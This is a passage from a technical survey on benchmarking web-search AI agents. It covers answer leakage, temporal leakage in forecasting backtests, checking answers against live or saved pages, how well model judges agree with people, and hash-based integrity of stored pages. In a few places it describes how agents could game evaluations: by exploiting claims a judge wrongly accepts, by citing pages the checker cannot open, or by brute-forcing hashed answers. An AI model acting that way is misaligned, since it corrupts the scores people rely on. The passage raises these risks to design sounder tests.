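| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 95% | 87% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 98% | 95% |
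| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 89% | 76% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97% | 91% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 74% | 41% |

The study reports over 95% accuracy once the agent has found the answer, regardless of how hard the questions are. This claim is too strong for MedXpertQA and Medbullets, and the 100% accuracy on HLE-149 is based on three questions.

Tracking the agent's tentative answers within a question gives better evidence. On MedQA, the agent was right 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time just after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated, because a step without a tentative answer counts as wrong. But an extra step of searching doesn't explain it, since accuracy fell from 48% to 31% after the agent saw only benchmark metadata.

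The effect of leakage on a benchmark's overall score is harder to estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions. The figure seems to be the difference between the overall score, 24.8%, and the score on questions with no sign of leakage, 20.8%. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, which may differ in difficulty. The three leaked answers make up only 2% of the questions, so they can't have added more than two percentage points. On MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to a quarter of the questions, the same comparison would suggest that leakage lowered the score by almost three points.

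A more direct estimate for MedMCQA uses the 507 questions with leaked answers, of which the agent got about 481 right. Its accuracy on questions with metadata leakage alone was 84%, and at that rate it would have got about 428 of the 507 right. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaked answers added about 53 correct answers, or 2.5 points on the whole benchmark.

Leakage can also be common without affecting the score much. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaked answers could add little to its score.

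Restricting an agent to reliable sources doesn't necessarily keep it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, an agent that searches curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found none for the same 100 questions. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 questions written from PubMed articles, it found the answers to most of them (the paper gives both 65% and 78%).

A frozen copy therefore prevents this kind of leakage only if it doesn't contain the answers. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, lets agents search a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026 and requires anyone who runs the tasks with search to use a snapshot from before the tasks' release. This rule works for new tasks, but many medical benchmarks take their questions from exams that may have been online for years before the benchmark existed.

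### Why a publication date is not enough

To test forecasting without waiting months for the outcome, researchers ask an agent about an event that has already happened and try to hide everything published after a cutoff date. This is called backtesting. The easiest way to hide later material is with a search engine's date filter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and, for each one, collected about 100 pages that Google dated before the question opened. A third of the pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one revealed it outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages. Its grades matched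 people's on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- The page changes after publication. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- Something beside the article changes. A 2016 article had a list of related stories that mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
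- The page gives the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had been none by 2024.

An earlier cutoff leaves more time for pages to be updated with information from after that date. In Google's results, 46% of pages contained such information for cutoffs in 2021, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

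To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

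The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A model that read only pages without later information scored 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. Its score improved to 0.108 when it read pages that contained strong evidence or the answer. The difference overstates the typical effect of leaks, because the test covered only 93 questions for which an answer page existed, and the model saw the leaking pages without the many harmless ones that a search would also return.

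Even if every page had the right date, the order of the search results could still hint at later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Google doesn't use its 2022 ranking when someone searches for pages from 2022. When they searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although the institute became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned results about US politics, but that association became strong only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The researchers can't prove that later events caused these rankings, because nobody saved the results that Google would have shown at the time.

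This problem remains if a live search engine ranks the stored pages. Some forecasting benchmarks send the agent's query to Google and keep only the results they have old copies of. The agent can't read anything new, but pages that became important later may still be at the top. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-counting formula or an older model, though either may find worse pages.

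### How FABench screens the web

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a forecasting benchmark that combines an archive with live search. For each of its 287 questions, an agent must forecast as if the date were 1 July 2026. In one, the agent must forecast whether the first estimate of the UK's economic growth in the second quarter will be above 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics published that estimate on 13 August. Because the question is about the first estimate, later revisions can't change the answer.

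FABench's archive holds about 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl captured before 1 July, and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. When the agent asks for ten search results, FABench takes up to five from each source. These pages can't describe what happened afterwards, and later events can't influence the ranking either, because it uses word statistics from the archive alone.

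The live results go through several steps before the agent sees them:

1. Google's date filter narrows the search to pages that claim to be from before July.
2. FABench drops pages from prediction markets, so that the agent can't copy the odds, and replaces Wikipedia articles with their old versions.
3. It downloads each remaining page as it is now and removes menus and advertisements.
4. A language model reviews the page. It removes any leftover lists of related stories, then decides whether the rest was public before July. If it is unsure, it can search the web, but the agent never sees what it finds.
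5. If the page contains later information or its timing remains unclear, FABench withholds the whole page and doesn't replace it.

The agent also never sees the search engine's own titles and summaries, because Google writes those today.

The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer. A reviewer that knew the answer might remove an honest prediction because it turned out to be right. This happened in another benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter withheld a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before they were announced. Removing correct predictions makes the agent's task unfairly hard. The task would be too easy if wrong predictions were removed instead.

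In the runs that used only screened live search, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, counting a page again each time a search returned it. To test the reviewer's consistency, Wang, Wang and Deng had the same model review 3,087 pages twice, once with little reasoning and once with a lot. Its decisions matched on 95.7% of the pages. With little reasoning, it passed 14 pages (0.5%) that it judged to contain later information when it reasoned more. The model could have missed some leaks in both reviews, and this test doesn't measure how many.

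In a similar benchmark, *OracleProto* (2026), a language model checked 10,000 search results that had passed the benchmark's filter and flagged 137 as stating facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. At that rate of 1.37%, an agent that saw 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks were independent. Many of those leaks would have nothing to do with the agent's question, however.

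FABench's best evidence that little leaked information gets past its screening is that all eight models forecast only slightly better with screened live search than with the archive alone. The average improvement was 0.92 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score, or about 0.008 on the ordinary scale. Some of that probably comes from useful old pages that the archive lacks. Leakage could have improved scores by more than 0.008 only if the live results were otherwise worse than the archive's.

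### How well a commercial snapshot keeps its date

OWE-Bench's snapshot comes from Exa, a company that sells web search to AI developers. The tester sets the cutoff for every request, and the agent can't see or change it. Cole and colleagues report several tests of the service.

The most basic test looked for 1,100 items that didn't exist at the cutoff, and the snapshot returned none of them. If they were a fair sample, the snapshot probably returns less than about 0.3% of all such items. A review of the search results, however, found content that was too new or that nobody could date in three of 300 sessions searching for research papers and one of 300 searching for code libraries.

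In another test, a model forecast the outcomes of 150 Polymarket questions that were already settled. It did about as well as the market price at each question's cutoff when it used results from the snapshot, but it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score when results were filtered only by publication date. That is roughly the difference between a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time (a Brier score of 0.16) and one who says 88% and is right 88% of the time (0.106).

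Market prices are a useful benchmark because they reflect much of what people knew at the time. A model that beats them by a wide margin may have seen later information. A small lead is weaker evidence of this, since the three best models on FABench slightly outscored the market on 54 questions despite FABench's stricter screening. The OWE-Bench result is convincing because the lead disappeared when only the source of the pages changed.

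Search rankings in the snapshot still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. This bias probably matters little for OWE-Bench, because giving agents web search had no measurable effect on their average score. It matters more in forecasting, where a clue about which topic became important can be part of the answer.

### Later information in the model and the question

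An archive controls what an agent reads during the test, but not what its model learned in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes how a model trained on text from after the cutoff can learn an outcome without seeing the benchmark question. For example, an article about a new president's first budget reveals who won the election.

The obvious remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training ended, but the cutoff dates that developers publish may not be accurate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody adds newer facts to the model's instructions.

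Most of the models in FABench came out after 1 July 2026, so that limit can't be used for them, and Wang, Wang and Deng had to estimate when training ended for several. They therefore also tested the models without search. The best model scored 55 on a 100-point scale, on which always answering 50% scores 50. This suggests that the models had not learned the outcomes in training.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2021 somebody asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester uses this question in 2025, the answer has to be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. An agent that knows the date of the test can work this out without any evidence about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Testers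 can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

A milder version of the problem affects questions that people or models write after the event. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them is usually yes. FABench tries to avoid this by choosing events from calendars and news published before the cutoff, but the models that wrote some of its first questions could see the outcomes.

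### The case against freezing

The most common objection to a frozen copy is that an agent may fail because the page it needs is missing, as happened with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that some developers use for training. In FABench, searching the archive improved the models' forecasts on health questions by 2.3 points on the 100-point scale compared with no search, while screened live search improved them by 6.2. The archive probably helped less because regulators and companies publish the decisive information on their own sites, which a news archive may not cover. For finance and economics, the archive did at least as well as screened live search.

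Models that had both sources did no better overall than models that had only one. Runs that combine the two also can't be repeated exactly, because live results change. Screening is at least affordable, since the reviews for all of FABench's runs cost about $1,200. A larger archive would keep the guarantee and fill some of the gaps, but nobody can predict every page an agent might request.

Another worry is that self-hosted sites are too artificial. A mock shop may have no pop-ups, bot checks or sudden redesigns, so an agent could do well there and fail on a real one. This objection is serious if the test is meant to predict how an agent will perform for customers, but weaker if the aim is to compare agents, because a bot check that blocks one run and not another adds noise to the comparison. The worry also applies less to archives, which contain real pages. A reasonable compromise is to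 compare agents on self-hosted sites and then try the best ones on a small number of live tasks.

Copyright limits who can use a frozen copy, since most pages belong to other people. ClueWeb22 is for research only, and researchers must sign an agreement to use it, whereas the newer collection in *DeepResearchGym* is available immediately. Wang, Wang and Deng plan to publish a list of the news captures and Wikipedia versions in their archive so that others can rebuild it, which will work only as long as Common Crawl and Wikipedia keep those copies. A tester can instead offer search over the collection as a service, as Exa does, but without proof that the copy is unchanged, users have to trust the provider. Testers can avoid most of these problems by inventing the sites themselves.

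The hardest objection to answer is that a frozen copy can't test whether an agent finds current information. It can test whether the agent reads a hotel's price correctly, but not whether it notices that the price changed this morning. Testers can make new copies regularly, and FABench already has a set of questions for another date, 1 March 2026. New copies are necessary anyway, because models eventually learn the outcomes in training. But each copy comes with new questions, so a higher score next year could mean either a better agent or an easier set. Even a new copy is out of date as soon as a price changes, so testers have to compare an agent's answer with today's page to find out whether it can report today's price.

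## Judging answers against pages as they stand

A tester can check an answer without knowing in advance what it will be. The task's author writes down the criteria that any acceptable answer must meet, instead of storing the name of one hotel. For example, the answer must give a room for two on the right nights, a price within the budget, and a link to a page that shows both. Two agents can then choose different hotels and both pass. The criteria stay the same from year to year, but the checker applies them to the pages as they are at the time of the check.

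### Fixed criteria, open answers

Huang and colleagues designed EverydayBench around this idea. Each of its 77 tasks has 7.6 success criteria on average, and at least three people had to agree on them before the scored runs began. One task asks for one to three studio flats to rent. The benchmark checks the result in three ways:

- A program makes exact checks, such as recalculating each flat's monthly cost and comparing it with the limit.
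- A language model judges whether the pages that the agent cited, fetched at scoring time, support claims such as the rent and the move-in date.
- A language model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of good and bad work. It also sees what the other two checks found.

A task passes if the weighted average reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed the most tasks, 54.55% each. Comparing claims with the cited pages catches errors that look plausible on their own. One agent wrote that CVPR, a computer vision conference, would be in Nashville in 2027, but the page it cited listed Seattle.

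*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses more and smaller checks. For each of its 130 search tasks, a script breaks the requirements into an average of 34 yes-or-no checks, some of them essential. If a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget and the total exceeds it, the whole answer scores zero. If the total is within the budget and four of the five pieces meet their own requirements, the answer scores 0.8. A language model compares the answer's claims with the text and a screenshot of the cited page.

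Judging an answer against the current page works only when the page can confirm the answer. A page can show that a room costs $120, but not that every other room in New York costs more. *Mind2Web 2* therefore mostly avoids words like "cheapest". It also leaves out tasks whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates.

### The same answers, scored a month later

Huang and colleagues measured how much a score depends on when the answers are judged. They judged the same set of agents' answers to all 77 tasks three times. The mean score was 68.98% when they judged the answers immediately, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

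The researchers also ran three agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in two rounds 30 days apart and judged each run promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the three agents ranked in the same order both times. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between agents (87.4%) gave the same result in both rounds.

The answers in the delay experiment never changed, so the agents can't have caused the 7.6-point loss. Inconsistent judging is also an unlikely cause, because when Huang and colleagues scored another fixed set of answers five times, the results differed by less than one point. Most of the loss must therefore come from what the checker found on the web.

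The experiment doesn't show what the checker found on the pages. A flat may have become more expensive, a site may have moved the listing, or a server may have started to block the checker. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in web content, but they don't report how much each cause contributed. They also didn't test whether late judging preserves the ranking, since both runs in the ranking test were judged promptly. A delay could lower the score of an agent that cites shops and booking sites more than the score of one that cites encyclopedias.

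A delay in judging could affect the pass rate even more than the mean score. Across the 19 main configurations, 31.7% of runs reached the 85% pass mark, but only 18.4% would have reached 90%. If a delay took five points off every run's score, the pass rate would therefore fall by about 13 points. The real losses were probably uneven, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to judge all agents equally soon after they finish.

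### Running a reference solution alongside the agent

Another way to get a current answer is to store a program that finds it. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each of 320 questions comes with a program that visits a chosen website and extracts the answer during the test. For a question about what is on tomorrow at China's National Centre for the Performing Arts, the program works out tomorrow's date, opens the venue's calendar and looks for matching events. The best models answered about 46% of the questions correctly. A common mistake was treating a date on a page as today's date, which a test with stored answers might never reveal.

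A language model wrote the programs. It returned one for 71% of the websites or questions it attempted, and 96.3% of those passed human review. The model had to write code that reports its errors, but this doesn't catch every failure. As printed in the paper, the theatre program answers that there are no performances whenever it finds no matching links. If the venue changed how it writes dates, the program could give that answer on a night with three shows, and the checker would mark every agent that read the calendar correctly as wrong.

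*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent instead of a program. Its 101 tasks require agents to combine online tools, for example to list every Airbnb property near a basketball arena at $150 to $160 a night. While the tested agent works out its own approach, a reference agent follows a plan that people have checked, and a language model then compares the two results. This method can test requests for "all" or "the cheapest", which a single cited page can't settle, if the plan covers the right places to search. Preparing the plans took about 120 hours of expert work, and each plan had to succeed in at least three trial runs.

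The reference answer can be wrong if the plan is flawed or the reference agent follows it badly. The two agents may also read the same page several minutes apart, and the page may change in between. A tester could run the reference agent before and after the tested agent, and discard the task if the two reference answers differ. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) applies the same method to company data by running the reference code in parallel with the agent on the same data. This is easier when the tester controls the database.

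### Keeping tasks usable

Up-to-date answers don't help if the task has expired or is worded unclearly. Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates in Emergence WebVoyager and name the required website in each of its 535 tasks. A person may step in if the site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that tests whether a visitor is human. The agent may try again after an outage or a block, but not after its own mistake.

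Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and OpenAI had excluded an unknown number of tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of better scoring alone. Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of websites.

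*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the search for expired tasks. Its 2,524 requests, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", depend on a simulated user's browsing history. Before each round of testing, software repeats recorded visits to the websites, as in Pan and colleagues' system. If at least three visits still end on the recorded pages, the task stays. Otherwise, a language model is given the item to look for and tries to reach it by another route. If that fails too, the maintainers choose a new item that fits the same preference, or exclude the task. They publish each revision with a version number and a list of exclusions.

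Repeating the visits takes little compute because it needs no language model, but it tests only whether the software reaches the right page. That page could show a new price or have lost the relevant paragraph. Such changes matter little when the task is to find a book's page, but much more when it is to report the book's price.

### How often model judges agree with people

Most of these methods rely on a language model to compare texts. Researchers often measure its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Huang and colleagues had two people label 90 pairs of claims and cited pages. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) had a reviewer check 946 answers against the pages agents had cited for them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares a model's classification of citation errors with the majority view of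 three people.

| What the model judged | Kappa between model and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against cited pages (Huang and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Quality of the result (Huang and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Answers against cited pages (Liu and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Types of citation error (*Verified Misguidance*) | 0.79–0.88 | – |
| Results against a reference answer (Yin and colleagues) | above 0.85 | – |

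These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks differ and some of the calculations treat near misses more leniently than others. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a test of citations in answers to legal questions. Agreement with a human reviewer on 65 claims fell below a kappa of 0.55, the minimum Yuan and Wang had set beforehand.

*Mind2Web 2* reports the highest accuracy. A person repeated 720 of its automatic checks and disagreed with the model on 35. A developer of the judging scripts reviewed the disagreements and blamed 27 on the person, one on conflicting sources and seven on the automatic check, which gives an accuracy of 99%. The review would have missed any mistake that the person and the model both made, and the developer wasn't neutral. If errors were independent, about 28% of answers with 34 checks would contain at least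 one wrong verdict even at 99% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also planted 472 errors in answers to test their judge. It caught 90.7% of them, including 85.8% of altered values such as prices. But it also flagged 11.7% of 120 unaltered claims that it had previously accepted. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 claims were false, the judge would flag about 91 false claims and 105 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

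Such errors distort an average less than an individual verdict. Liu and colleagues found that automatic scores for single responses differed from human scores by 4.9 points on average, but the average automatic score was only 0.8 points too high. A benchmark can average over hundreds of responses, but in training an agent can learn to exploit any kind of false claim that the judge regularly accepts. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the scoring scripts for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly to stop people from training agents on them.

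### When the price changes before scoring

If an agent correctly reports a room at $120, but the hotel raises the price to $135 before the checker opens the page, the checker will find the claim unsupported. If such a price changes once every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that it is still the same is 99.6% after an hour, 90% after a day and 14% after 20 days. An answer that depends on five such prices, each changing independently, has a 61% chance of still being correct after a day.

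Huang and colleagues defend the lower score by arguing that an outdated recommendation is less useful to the person who acts on it. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show whether a traveller can still book the room. But the score is a poor measure of the agent's skill, because no agent can report a price that the hotel hasn't set yet. To measure skill, the tester should check the price immediately or use a copy of the page from the time of the agent's visit.

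### When a cited page blocks the checker

A site may block the checker from a page that the agent and ordinary visitors can open. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) counts a link as accessible if the server returns status code 200, but that code is weak evidence that the checker has reached the real page.

The checker also needs a rule for pages it can't read. *Mind2Web 2* counts claims that cite them as unsupported, although people first open blocked pages by hand where they can. Yuan and Wang count unreachable pages as failures, so that an agent can't gain by inventing addresses. EverydayBench records the claim as unverified and lets the rubric judge decide how much that matters. EverydayBench's rule is fairer to an honest agent, but using it in training could teach an agent to cite pages the checker can't open.

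Liu and colleagues avoid choosing by reporting two scores. They mark an answer as unverifiable only if every page cited for it fails because of an access problem, such as a timeout or a bot check. For a task that requires at least *N* answers, of which the checker confirms *C* and can't verify *U*, the scores are:

*lower score = min(C, N) ÷ N*

*upper score = min(C + U, N) ÷ N*

If a task needs five answers and the checker confirms three, rejects one and can't verify one, the score lies between 60% and 80%.

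Across 16 models, 3.6% to 11.0% of answers were unverifiable. The lower and upper scores were 38.5 and 50.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49.2 and 54.0 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen's lead of nearly 11 points on the lower score would disappear only if nearly all of Gemini's unverifiable answers were right and nearly all of Qwen's were wrong. The lower score is safer for training because citing a blocked page can't raise it.

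### When someone chooses or writes the page to pass

A checker that reads only the pages an agent cites lets the agent choose the evidence. The agent may stop at the first page that agrees with its answer, or publish its own page and cite it. *Mind2Web 2* assumes that cited pages are truthful and requires only one to support a claim. In one case, an agent answered 2016 and cited two pages, one giving 2016 and the other 2017. The answer was acceptable because one page confirmed it.

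An agent can also cite a real document that is no longer in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether model judges catch such citations when given a record of replaced documents. When the record was correct, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. But when the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of those outdated citations than they had from the documents alone. Warning the judges that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the four, but also brought back their false alarms.

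Task authors can limit which pages may support an answer. In the flat-hunting task, claims about rent and availability must come from the exact listing page that the property controls. This excludes invented review sites, but it doesn't stop a landlord from posting a false rent to attract agents. A reference solution reads a source that the tester chose, so a page written by the agent has no effect unless the reference reads it too. But if somebody has tampered with the tester's source, the agent and the reference may both report the false value, and their agreement makes it look reliable.

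### Saving the page that the agent saw

Many of these problems arise because the agent and the judge open the page separately. A tester could instead save each page as the agent receives it and give that copy to the judge. A later price change would then not affect the score, and the site couldn't block the judge. Other people could also repeat the scoring years later with a better judge.

Existing systems do only part of this. *Mind2Web 2* saves the cited pages before judging, so every check uses the same copy. Its developers say the copies show the exact state of the pages when the agents answered, but the software downloads the pages only after the answers are finished, so a price could change in between. LongSearchEval records the page content that its tools return to the agent, but its judge fetches the cited pages again to decide whether an answer is correct.

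Saving the original pages is difficult with commercial agents that don't reveal everything they read. It also requires a recorder that the agent can't control. The copy may still be incomplete. Four of the seven errors in the *Mind2Web 2* audit occurred because the software hadn't captured information in a collapsed section of the page.

A copy of what the agent saw also doesn't show whether the user can confirm the answer. In *Mind2Web 2*, Operator found the right page for one task but gave a link that differed from the real address by a few words. A judge with only the saved page would see that the information was correct and miss the broken link. The tester should therefore check both versions:

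| Saved page supports the claim | Cited page supports it at scoring | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent read correctly, and the claim still holds |
| Yes | No | The page changed or became inaccessible, or the agent gave the wrong link |
| No | Yes | The agent guessed or used another source, or the page changed to match the claim |
| No | No | The claim has no support |

In the delay experiment, this comparison would have separated answers that were wrong from the start from those that lost their support later. Saved pages are therefore worth the extra work whenever a test involves prices or other facts that change quickly. But a saved page can still be false, and whoever stores it can edit it. If a developer runs its own test and keeps the only copies, nobody else can tell whether the saved price is the one its agent saw.

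## Showing that a stored copy has not been altered

A tester who saved a hotel's page during a test could change the price in the file from $135 to $120 a month later, and the edited file would look as genuine as the original. Other people therefore need a way to check that nobody has changed the copy since a stated time. This property is called integrity, though archivists usually call it fixity. A copy with integrity can still show a false price if the hotel posted one.

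### Hashes, timestamps and public logs

A hash, a short value that a program computes from a file, can show whether a stored copy has changed. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The probability that an altered file has the same hash by chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. With MD5, an older method, a laptop can make such a pair in seconds, so a dishonest benchmark author could publish the hash of one answer file and later swap in the other.

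If the tester records the file's hash on the day of the test, anyone can recompute it later and compare the two. But a tester who can edit the file can probably edit the record too. Publishing a list of hashes helps, because people who download it have copies that the tester can't change. This works only if someone keeps a copy of the list and can show when they got it.

A trusted timestamp adds an outside witness to the date. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard for such timestamps, the process has four steps:

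1. The tester computes the file's hash and sends it to a timestamping authority, an organisation that offers this service. The file itself stays with the tester.
2. The authority adds the current time to the hash and signs both with a private key that only it holds.
3. The tester stores the signed result, known as a token, with the file.
4. Years later, anyone can hash the file again, compare the result with the hash in the token, and check the signature with the authority's public key.

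The token shows that the file existed by that time. The file could be much older, and a dishonest authority could have signed a false date.

A public append-only log makes false dates harder to pass off. The operator adds new hashes at the end, never removes any, and combines them all in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each value is the hash of the two values below it. For four files with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, where *H* is the hash function, the value at the top is:

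*root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))*

A change to any of the four files changes the root. To prove that the third file is in the log, the operator only has to supply *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), from which anyone can recompute the root. The proof grows slowly, from two values for four files to 20 for a million. A similar proof shows that a new root includes everything an old one did, so the operator can't quietly rewrite an entry once other people have saved the old root. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so they need to compare the roots they received.

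Some services store the root in Bitcoin's public ledger, which is copied across many computers. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) describes OriginStamp, which combines all the hashes it receives in a day and records the result in a Bitcoin transaction. A version of OriginStamp that accepted web addresses as well as files has gone offline.

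Even with a perfect log, a tester could register ten versions of a page and later reveal only the convenient one. The log therefore has to tie each task to a single entry, for example by listing the task's number next to the hash.

### An answer file that a benchmark downloads

Hashes would help in OSWorld. To score some tasks, its checker downloads a file with the correct answer from an outside host, first Google Drive and now Hugging Face. The same host stores the files that set up a task's starting state, so a change to them could alter the task itself. XLANG Lab says it moved the files because downloads were blocked, and doesn't mention hashes.

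Suppose the answer file is a spreadsheet with the total 24.93, and the benchmark's task list includes the file's hash. The checker downloads the file, computes its hash and stops if it differs from the listed one. This would detect a host sending an error page instead of the spreadsheet, which could otherwise look like a failure by the agent. It would also detect someone with access to the host changing the total to the figure their own agent gives. Download errors are probably much more common than sabotage, so the hash is worth recording even if no one tampers with the file.

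| What happens | Hash in the task list only | Hash in a public log as well |
|---|---|---|
| The download breaks off | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changes the answer file | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changes the answer file and the task list | Missed | Detected, if somebody checks the log |
| The answer was wrong when the author stored it | Missed | Missed |
| The agent finds and reads the answer file | Missed | Missed |

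Anyone who can edit both the file and the list can make them match again. A benchmark's maintainers usually can, and so can a developer who runs a private copy. The log shows the change but not the reason for it, so an honest correction from 24.93 to 25.27 looks the same as tampering. Maintainers therefore need to publish each new hash with a version number and an explanation.

Hugging Face offers a simpler safeguard, because it keeps earlier versions of a dataset and gives each an identifier based on a hash. A task that requests a specific version by its identifier keeps getting the same file, while one that requests the latest version gets the current file, which may have changed.

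Publishing hashes can also leak short answers. If the answer is a price below $10,000, there are only a million possibilities, and an agent could hash them all within seconds and see which one matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the test is over.

### Why web pages are harder than files

A web page usually consists of many files. The Internet Archive's copy of a NASA page about carbon dioxide has 224 parts, including 201 images. Archives usually store pages in the WARC (Web ARChive) format. A WARC file holds each part together with the browser's request, the server's reply and details such as the time of capture. WACZ, a newer format, packs WARC files into a ZIP file with an index for finding pages and a list of hashes.

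A tester who has the WARC file can hash it like any other file. Visitors to a public archive usually can't, because they see the page only through replay software. This software takes the page's parts out of the WARC file and reassembles them in a browser. It also changes links so that they lead to archived copies, and often adds a banner.

In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested whether archived pages keep the same hash each time they are replayed. They replayed 16,627 pages from 17 archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. For each replay, they used a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of all the page's parts into one. They found that 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about a sixth of those produced a different hash every time. The team had left out things it expected to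 vary, such as banners, and used the original text wherever an archive provided it, so a simple hash of what the visitor sees would probably be even less stable.

None of the causes they describe requires tampering:

- A page's own code may choose something at random. One archived government page showed three different header images over six months.
- Visiting a page can change the archive. When the team opened a page with a missing image, the Internet Archive fetched the image from the live web, and it was there the next day.
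- If the archive lacks a part from the right moment, it uses the copy closest in time, which may be a different copy on the next visit.
- Archives update their software. For years, the Internet Archive couldn't fully replay CNN's homepage, and an update then restored parts that it had stored all along.

The problem gets worse as a page has more parts. If each of the NASA page's 224 parts had a 99% chance of coming back unchanged, and the parts varied independently, the whole page would come back unchanged only about 11% of the time (0.99²²⁴). A changed hash is therefore very weak evidence that somebody altered a replayed page. The Merkle tree at least shows which part changed, so a person can tell a new header image from a new price.

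Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) propose a way to check whether a stored page's main text has changed without relying on the archive's own records, since anyone who breaks into an archive could change its hashes too. An independent server hashes the page's main file, publishes a record of the hash and has several archives save that record, which takes up about 2% as much space as the page. The record doesn't cover the images or how the page's parts fit together, and it can only reveal changes made after it was created.

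Such a record might have helped in 2018, when the US television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had fabricated posts on her old blog or in its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages, but no independent service could confirm that they were unchanged.

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by hashing the files they save themselves: the WARC file, a screenshot and the text that the agent received. They should hash these rather than a new capture of the page, which may differ. Even when the content is identical, two capture programs can produce different hashes because they compress it differently.

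### Archived pages that change without a change to the file

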